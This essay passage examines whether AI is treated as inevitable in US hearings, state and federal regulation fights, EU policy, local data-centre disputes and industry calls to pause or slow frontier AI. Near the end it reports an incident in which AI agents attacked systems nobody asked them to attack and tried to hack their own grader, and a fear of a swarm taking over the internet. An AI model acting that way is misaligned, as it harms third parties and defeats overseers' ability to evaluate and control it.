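Fourteen texts are still few, and Pérez-Urbina set out to measure trust in technology, not belief in its inevitability. Thiel trusts technology and thinks politics could defeat it, while somebody at MIRI may distrust it and fear that nobody will stop it. To find out how common inevitability claims are, a researcher would have to draw a large random sample from each movement and record separately whether a writer says that AI will come regardless, that it will come unless people act, or only that it ought to come.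 Several readers would need to classify the same passages independently, because one author can make all three claims in a single text, as Andreessen does in his manifesto.

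## Hearings, national strategies and disputes over regulation

Unlike manifesto writers, legislators who call AI unstoppable also draft bills and cast votes, so anyone can compare what they say with what they do. Leach studied what senators and witnesses said at the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered general rules, possible legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former company insiders.

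### What the senators said and did

Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that people at the hearings shared. She found three: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies serve the national interest if the government leaves them mostly free. In her account, industry witnesses introduced these beliefs and senators adopted them, often without the witnesses' qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer, but that its existing systems could not. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

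William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since developers had published their algorithms and anyone could send software around the world at the press of a button. Leach then cites Booker's remark about the genie as an example of a senator using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September, so Booker can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony. He may have picked it up from someone else in the industry or from ordinary English.

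Dally's argument is also narrower than it seems, because the most advanced models need large numbers of chips, and nobody can send chips at the press of a button. The US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since October 2022, so the company had a commercial interest in persuading senators that controls on AI were futile.

At the second hearing, in July 2023, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Four months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Leach takes the remark to mean that Blumenthal had given up on laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. But in the same passage Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which suggests he still thought law could be useful.

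About six weeks later, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published a framework for an AI law. Companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body with the power to audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and the government would limit exports of advanced models and chips to China and Russia. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing advanced systems before taking part in a federal testing programme. Congress has passed neither proposal, but they show that a senator can consider a pause unrealistic and still want strict rules. A regulator that can refuse a licence could also delay a particular company for much longer than six months.

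Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. She is openly critical of the industry, and she drew on theories of hidden power that would lead a researcher to expect to find such power. She gives typical passages but no counts, so a reader can't tell how often people called AI inevitable.

Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry doesn't match her own list. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix names 21 and labels only eight of them simply "tech industry". Three of those eight ran companies that worked on synthetic media or detecting it. She labels two others, Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as both academia and industry, and both argued for regulation.

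The study also does not test whether the testimony changed anyone's mind. A researcher would need to know what the senators believed before the hearings, or compare them with similar senators who did not attend. Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, but it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, although the European Union (EU) and several American states had shown that such laws were possible. Disagreement between the parties and the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate could explain both failures.

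### Four governments with the same story

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares 14 official documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, dating from 2017 to 2021, and finds much the same sequence of arguments in all four countries. Leaders describe AI as a revolution already under way, then say that their country must keep up with its rivals, that the consequences are uncertain, and that the government must therefore lead. A Chinese plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition", a German strategy included the warning that "the fast beat the slow", and President Emmanuel Macron said the revolution was happening now and not in 50 or 60 years.

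Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership is in tension with the talk of revolution, because a technology that will transform society whatever anyone does would leave a leader little to do. They think uncertainty about the future helps leaders by giving them a reason to step in. The four governments wanted different things from AI. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and ethics, and French officials on goals such as medicine and cleaner transport. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American industry. The Chinese government hoped that AI would detect changes in public mood early and help in "maintaining social stability". Bareis and Katzenbach expect such visions to become hard to reverse once governments have funded them and written rules to support them.

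Some of the passages Bareis and Katzenbach quote don't go as far as claiming that AI is inevitable. The US Defense Department listed the consequences of a "failure to adopt AI", a warning that makes sense only if the country could fail to adopt it. In other passages, governments say only that AI is important or arriving quickly. Bareis and Katzenbach chose the quotations to illustrate an interpretation, without counting how often each idea appeared, and they picked four powerful countries that had already decided to compete.

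The comparison is still useful because the four governments told a similar story about AI and then made different laws, so the story can't explain the differences. France and Germany are bound by the EU's AI Act. Chinese regulators require companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment before release. The United States has no comparable national law.

This bears on Boine's larger claim, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what they regulate and what they leave alone. If she is right, the stories that shape their decisions are more likely to be about what AI is for, or the nation's place in the world, than about whether AI is coming.

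There was less agreement outside government. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a 2023 study in which Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific questions. Groups also described the problems differently, and many disagreed with the lawmakers.

So belief in inevitability had not ended the debate in Europe. But people who think that law is futile may not respond to a consultation, and companies may write what they expect to be persuasive. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), which examined an earlier EU consultation that drew 1,216 contributions in 2020, acknowledges that participants in such consultations may not be representative.

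### "Law cannot keep up" and "law would cost us the lead"

Bakiner's respondents were arguing about both what law can do to a technology and what it should do. Opponents of AI regulation often conflate these questions. They may argue that legislators are too slow to control AI, or that legislators could control it but doing so would give another country the lead.

Doezema and Frahm, in their essay for The New Atlantis, trace the complaint about slowness back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes two modern versions. The first, the "pacing problem", is that legal institutions change more slowly than technology. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Legislators don't yet know what a technology will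 do at the stage when, as Winner observed, people can most easily change it.

The AI Act shows that the delay can be real. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and left out general-purpose systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for such systems before passing the Act in 2024. But the gap was partly political, because large technology companies had lobbied to keep general-purpose systems out of the law, according to The New Atlantis.

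Existing law can also apply to a new product at once. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT under privacy rules that predated it. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes the authority had requested. Legislators can shorten the delay further by letting a specialist agency update the details, just as agencies, rather than parliaments, approve each new medicine.

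The complaint that regulation would make a country lose its lead in AI depends on the law being effective, since rules that companies could ignore would not slow them down. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable worldwide can still fear that a strict law would make one country lose its lead, but the fear is justified only if the law hurts domestic companies more than foreign ones. A testing requirement for every system sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, would not necessarily do that.

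The size of the lead and the kind of rule also matter. Suppose a country's companies are eight months ahead of their nearest rival. If a testing rule delays each product by two months without slowing the research behind it, their lead in products falls to six months and stays there. If a rule instead slows their research by 10 per cent while the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by about 1.2 months a year and disappears after six or seven years. A legislator might readily accept the first rule but reject the second.

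### California's two bills

The arguments against California's Senate Bill 1047 were almost entirely about losing the lead in AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

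The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reports that much of the industry fought even this narrow bill. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic, another leading developer, also opposed it at first. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California". None of these objections depended on the claim that AI is inevitable, and the members of Congress feared that a single state could seriously damage the industry.

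Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to the pressure on him, which is plausible but hard to prove. He said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some uses. In the month before the veto he had signed more than a dozen other bills on AI, so he evidently thought the law could regulate the technology. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

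Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and undergo audits. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more openness from developers.

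The changes to the bill explain Newsom's 2025 decision better than a growing sense of inevitability does. AI systems had improved a great deal since his 2024 decision, so such a sense should have made him less willing to sign. Lobbying probably explains some of the changes, since the parts that Wiener removed were among those that companies had most disliked.

### The race in Paris and Washington

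Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that the future would belong to those who built. His warning about regulation is close to the opposite of an inevitability claim, because it implies that governments could stop the industry.

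Vance also objected to European governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The AI Now Institute says the administration presented such foreign regulation as an economic attack on them. A wish to protect their sales in Europe is therefore enough to explain much of the speech, whatever Vance believed about AI's future.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI, but that who will win is undecided. It proposed faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of the limits on chip sales to rivals. It also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The chip limits show that the government believes policy can affect how AI spreads.

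Rivalry with China explains the plan better than inevitability does, and it also explains the continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations. In October 2024, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already urged greater investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China, as the AI Now Institute notes. The administrations disagreed, however, about what the rivalry required. Biden officials combined that aim with an executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

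Carvão and colleagues observe that American politicians present AI as a winner-takes-all race, which can make doubters look unpatriotic. The race argument could therefore influence even officials who don't find it convincing, since those who privately want stricter rules may keep quiet to avoid appearing to help China.

### The fight over state laws

The main American dispute over AI regulation in 2025 was whether federal law should override state laws, which is known as pre-emption. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. Republican governors objected, and so did attorneys general from both parties. Many of them wanted to keep laws protecting children, consumers and artists.

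Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, accepted this compromise and then abandoned it. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the result shows that the race argument could lose to federalism, even with one party in control of Congress and the White House. The states' defenders only had to show that their existing laws protected someone, not that anybody could stop AI.

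The administration and its allies then tried other approaches. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of them by reporting the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group.

| Date | Proposal | Result or status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | President Trump ordered a task force to sue states, and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money |
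| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment |
| November 2026 | Revised approach to the FRONTIER Act | A Democratic sponsor proposed letting stricter state laws stand |

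Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argued at each step that the administration lacked the power to override state law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal laws override conflicting state laws, but an executive order is not a law passed by Congress. The FTC argued that some state AI rules conflict with existing federal law. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. As of late November 2026, no court had settled the question.

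Federal pressure may still have helped weaken Colorado's AI law. The state passed a broad law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits aren't the only explanation, though, because Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost.

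In the June 2026 draft, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The proposal would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

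This disagreement was over which government should regulate AI and how strictly. Legislators who believed AI could not be controlled would have had no reason to bargain over audits.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. The areas overlap heavily with California's Senate Bill 53, the country's best-known state law on advanced AI, so even the narrower bill could affect that law.

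Trahan's November proposal would turn the national rules into a floor. If a federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, a state could still require them to report it within three. Under a federal ceiling, only the fifteen-day limit would apply. State laws that are stricter in one respect and looser in another are harder cases, because somebody would have to decide whether they protect people more overall.

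Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the following days. Many things move share prices, but investors certain that politicians could not affect AI companies would have had no reason to sell because of an election.

### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence who writes the rules. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million pledged. Its largest backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The committee favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress.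 Meta set up its own committees, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

Large donations to Leading the Future cannot explain every defeat for regulation. Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 almost a year before the committee existed, and the House passed the ten-year bar three months before it did. Ordinary lobbying could have influenced both decisions.

The committees' influence since then is harder to measure, partly because the most effective spending may have effects that never show up in a vote. A state legislator who sees millions of dollars going into advertisements against Bores may decide not to introduce an AI bill. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing legislators who had shown similar interest in AI, in places where the committees had spent heavily and places where they had not. The midterm results are of little use in judging whether the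 money worked, because Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties.

### Brussels changes its timetable

European companies made the argument about losing the lead before the AI Act was finished. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter from more than 160 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus. They warned that compliance costs and liability would drive innovative companies and investors away and leave Europe less productive than the United States. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, compared the Act with the EU's data-protection law, which he considered too complicated.

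Legislators passed the Act anyway, but the Commission later became more receptive to such complaints. In February 2025 it withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. That November it proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also proposed to delay the rules for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028.

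The Commission's main practical reason for a delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies did not know how to comply. The law had failed to keep up with its own timetable rather than with AI. Companies had also asked for a delay, American officials were pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, and European leaders were worried about slow growth.

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) examined the vision of the future behind the EU's approach to AI. They compared the AI Act with the 2019 ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission and the 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. In their reading, EU officials treat AI as both a threat and a remedy, and let the largest companies share in supervising themselves. They also note that the Commission's 2025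 plan for AI adopted the language of an "AI race" in which Europe risked falling behind.

Their study also contains a rival explanation, since they report that no industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than technology. A close reading of three official texts can't separate the effect of the vision from that of the lobbying, especially if lobbyists helped spread the vision.

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, whereas an official who thought AI ungovernable would have wanted to repeal them. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the dispute over advanced AI, began to apply in August 2025 as planned. Europe's hesitation is therefore better evidence of the burden of regulating everyday uses of AI than of whether governments can regulate the most powerful systems.

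### Towns that refused data centres

Local councils have blocked some of the AI industry's expansion. In October 2025 Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who was lobbying for a data centre in Chandler, Arizona, warned local officials that federal pre-emption was coming. She argued that they could influence how such centres were built if they approved the project now, but would have no choice later. The city council unanimously rejected the project on 11 December, the day Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

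Sinema's warning was an inevitability claim about law rather than technology, and the council's vote shows that such claims can fail to persuade their audience. Residents elsewhere have also won. Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data-centre project in August 2025, and Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis the following month when the council seemed likely to reject it. The objections were mostly about water, electricity bills, noise and land use. Few of these campaigns tried to stop AI itself, which may have helped them, because a council can reject a data centre without taking a position on advanced AI.

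If one town refuses a data centre, the developer may simply build it in another. The developer in Tucson kept pursuing its project without the city. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until early 2022, and companies built many just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Scattered refusals by local councils mainly affect where data centres are built, but widespread refusals could limit how many are built. If a company needs ten sites and each council independently has an even chance of refusing, the company will have to apply to about twenty councils on average. This takes time and money, but the company still gets its ten data centres. If nine councils in ten refuse, it will need about a hundred applications and may run out of places with enough power and water.

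Limits on electricity can have a wider effect, because one decision covers many sites. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the national grid operator had by then effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator allowed new connections on condition that companies provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

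## Disputes over slowing or banning advanced AI

Some campaigners want to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems or ban it outright, which would restrict AI more directly than the limits Irish regulators placed on data centres to protect the electricity supply. The usual reply is the race argument, that a rival will go ahead anyway. The leading AI companies have relied on this argument since they started, mainly to explain why people who feared the technology should build it.

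### Why worried people founded AI companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several colleagues that December. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, left with some colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front.

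In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can change how its competitors build it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

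Altman started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company made it more accurate to say that somebody else would build advanced AI. Google would probably have carried on without any of them, so the founders may have changed the timing more than the outcome. But they can't treat the competition as something beyond human control, since they did much to create it.

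In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, the company would delay its work if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

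A careful company at the front of AI development reduces the danger only if it acts differently from a careless one. Anthropic could still test its models more thoroughly and publish more about their faults, but it had withdrawn the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice. Making a delay conditional on having a lead has some logic, because a company without one can delay only itself, but it also gives a company in a close race a permanent reason to keep going.

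### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

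Some opponents used the race argument. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause would benefit China. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, but added that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered xAI earlier the same month, so he may have wanted time to catch up. Some fierce critics of the industry also disliked the letter. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and her co-authors argued that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected the harm that companies were already doing.

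In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) raises a different objection, that nobody could have made good use of the proposed six-month pause. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research on the models, but governments could have used the time to write rules and work out how to check that companies obeyed them, both of which they still lacked three years later.

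The letter's failure is weak evidence that a pause is impossible, because its signatories could not verify that a laboratory had stopped and no government tried to enforce the proposal. Senator Blumenthal correctly predicted that a pause wasn't going to happen, but legislators like him helped cause that outcome.

The same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. They included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They left existing AI alone, which avoided one weakness of the 2023 letter. They also set conditions for ending the ban instead of a number of months, so they didn't have to explain what six months would achieve.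 But they didn't say who would decide whether a consensus existed, and the ban could last forever or end within a year depending on who did.

### The option of slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic itself asked for the means to slow down. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. In one test, Anthropic asked models to make a small training program run faster. One model made it three times faster in May 2025, and another made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on, and Favaro and Clark wrote that full self-improvement was "not inevitable".

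They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced work. They expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did. They thought a pause by one laboratory would do little except change which company was in front. For a joint pause, companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggered it, what ended it and who settled disputes. It would also need inspection, which would be harder than in nuclear arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

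This conditional promise is easy to make, because Anthropic doesn't have to do anything until others act. It still matters if several developers sincerely hold the same view. They are then in a situation like the version of the two-developer game in which each would rather wait if it trusted the other to wait, and a way to verify that the others are waiting could be enough to change what they do.

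The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was doubtful about the proposal. Its *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and predicts that self-improving systems will cut the time needed for innovation from months to seconds, which would leave inspectors no time to act. Favaro and Clark expected available computing power to determine the speed of innovation even then. Their prediction is more plausible because experiments take time to run on real chips. Those chips would also give inspectors something physical to look for.

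Others doubted the warning itself, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered their scepticism about how near self-improvement was. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese response, pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a value approaching $1 trillion. The timing alone doesn't reveal the motive, because a company about to sell shares gains from telling investors that its product is almost too powerful, but takes a risk by telling them that it might stop making it.

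In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. They agreed with defenders of the race that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they treated that pressure as a problem engineers and diplomats could work on, while others had treated it as a reason to give up.

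### What Amodei changed his mind about

In September 2026 Amodei went further than his employees had, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier he had thought a slowdown was almost impossible.

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing powerful AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for building it was so simple that its creation had probably been inevitable since people invented the transistor, or perhaps since they learned to control fire. If one company held back, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

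He did think that what he called a slight moderation was possible. Democracies could deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, gain a few years' lead, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. At Davos that month, he said that if America stopped selling the chips, the remaining race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and that he was confident they could work something out.

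In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing modeled on aviation safety. The proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of models that posed unacceptable risks in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei thought stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he didn't ask anyone to slow down.

| 2026 | Stopping or pausing | Slowing |
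|---|---|---|
| January | Untenable | Untenable if substantial; slight moderation possible with chip controls |
| June | No proposal | No proposal; tests before release instead |
| September | Pacing does not mean halting | Necessary, starting with steps that companies can take alone |
| November | "Infeasible and undesirable" | Necessary, with speed limits in law |

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take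 over the entire internet.

Both reasons concern danger, and neither is evidence that China had become more willing to reach an agreement or that inspectors had become better at detecting secret training. In the two-developer game, Amodei had lowered his estimate of what a developer gains by going ahead alone, while his view of the rival had hardly changed. He abandoned the narrower claim that nobody could do much about the pace, but did not withdraw his claim that somebody was bound to build powerful AI.

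In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that people who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about how fast it will otherwise advance. This fits Amodei, who changed his policy when he changed his forecast. Barnett and colleagues are an exception, since they expect full automation and want to speed it up. Mowshowitz also allows for disagreements about how dangerous a given ability is and what governments can do.

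Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law would otherwise prevent it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

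He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up America's lead. That is hard with the second step alone. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans slow down, they can delay by at most nine months before the Chinese catch up. If chip controls halve the speed of Chinese progress, the Chinese would need eighteen months to close the same gap, even if the Americans made no progress. So the plan needs either an agreement with China or very effective chip controls, and pressing hard for the controls could make an agreement more difficult.

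Slowing down also helps only if developers use the time to improve safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but expresses his own views, treats restraint as one factor in safe development, alongside progress in safety methods and risk evaluation. A company that slowed its training for a year but moved its safety researchers to product development would have done very little to make its AI safer.

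### Company leaders agree and governments do not

Other company leaders responded warmly. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days before the essay appeared and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

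President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner takes everything, slowing down is a mistake whenever a rival might keep going, so he didn't need to claim that AI was inevitable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent completed the argument by saying that China would not pause. His claim is plausible if it means that China would not stop while American companies carried on. But it leaves largely open whether China would accept limits that bound both countries, as Amodei's third step requires.

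The Chinese government has given evidence for both views. It has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and President Xi Jinping says the technology must remain under human control. The government also wants AI used throughout the economy within a few years and is paying for domestic chips to replace the American ones it can't buy.

European governments have less say over the speed of development, since the companies Amodei was addressing are mostly American, and the European Commission had already begun describing AI development as a race. But one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to sell those machines to China. If Europe joined an agreement to slow AI, its control of these machines would probably matter more than its AI companies.

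The White House responded to the companies with its own agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants people to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

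The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan by providing for outside evaluators, but it does not address the second or third. It refers vaguely to future laws, so a later government could build on it. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

By the end of September, three heads of leading companies had said that AI's pace could or should change, while the American government still argued as if it couldn't risk a change. One reason for the difference is that a law could slow OpenAI and Anthropic together, so neither would fall behind the other. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so their leaders have to rely on agreement and inspection. The companies also risked much less by calling for a slowdown than a president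 would by ordering one.

### Could the companies simply stop?

Anthropic could slow its own work without a treaty, and people had been telling AI companies this for some time. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that it stop. In London, Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind with a more modest demand, that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promise to halt if the other leading companies did. Hassabis was asked at Davos the following January whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused, and he said he thought so.

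The companies' best reply is that if one of ten developers withdrew, the chance that somebody builds the system would barely change. This assumes that the ten are interchangeable, whereas Amodei says that the leading company speeds up the others. If the leader stopped, its competitors would lose a rival to chase and a source of ideas to copy. But its investors might move their money to the next company, so the net effect is uncertain.

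Amodei's theory of the race to the top raises a further difficulty for him, because competitors that copy Anthropic's good practices might also copy a slowdown. They would probably copy it less readily, since hiring an auditor costs a company a little money, while a company that falls behind could lose the whole market. His examples of successful imitation, such as practices that attract recruits, mostly require little sacrifice.

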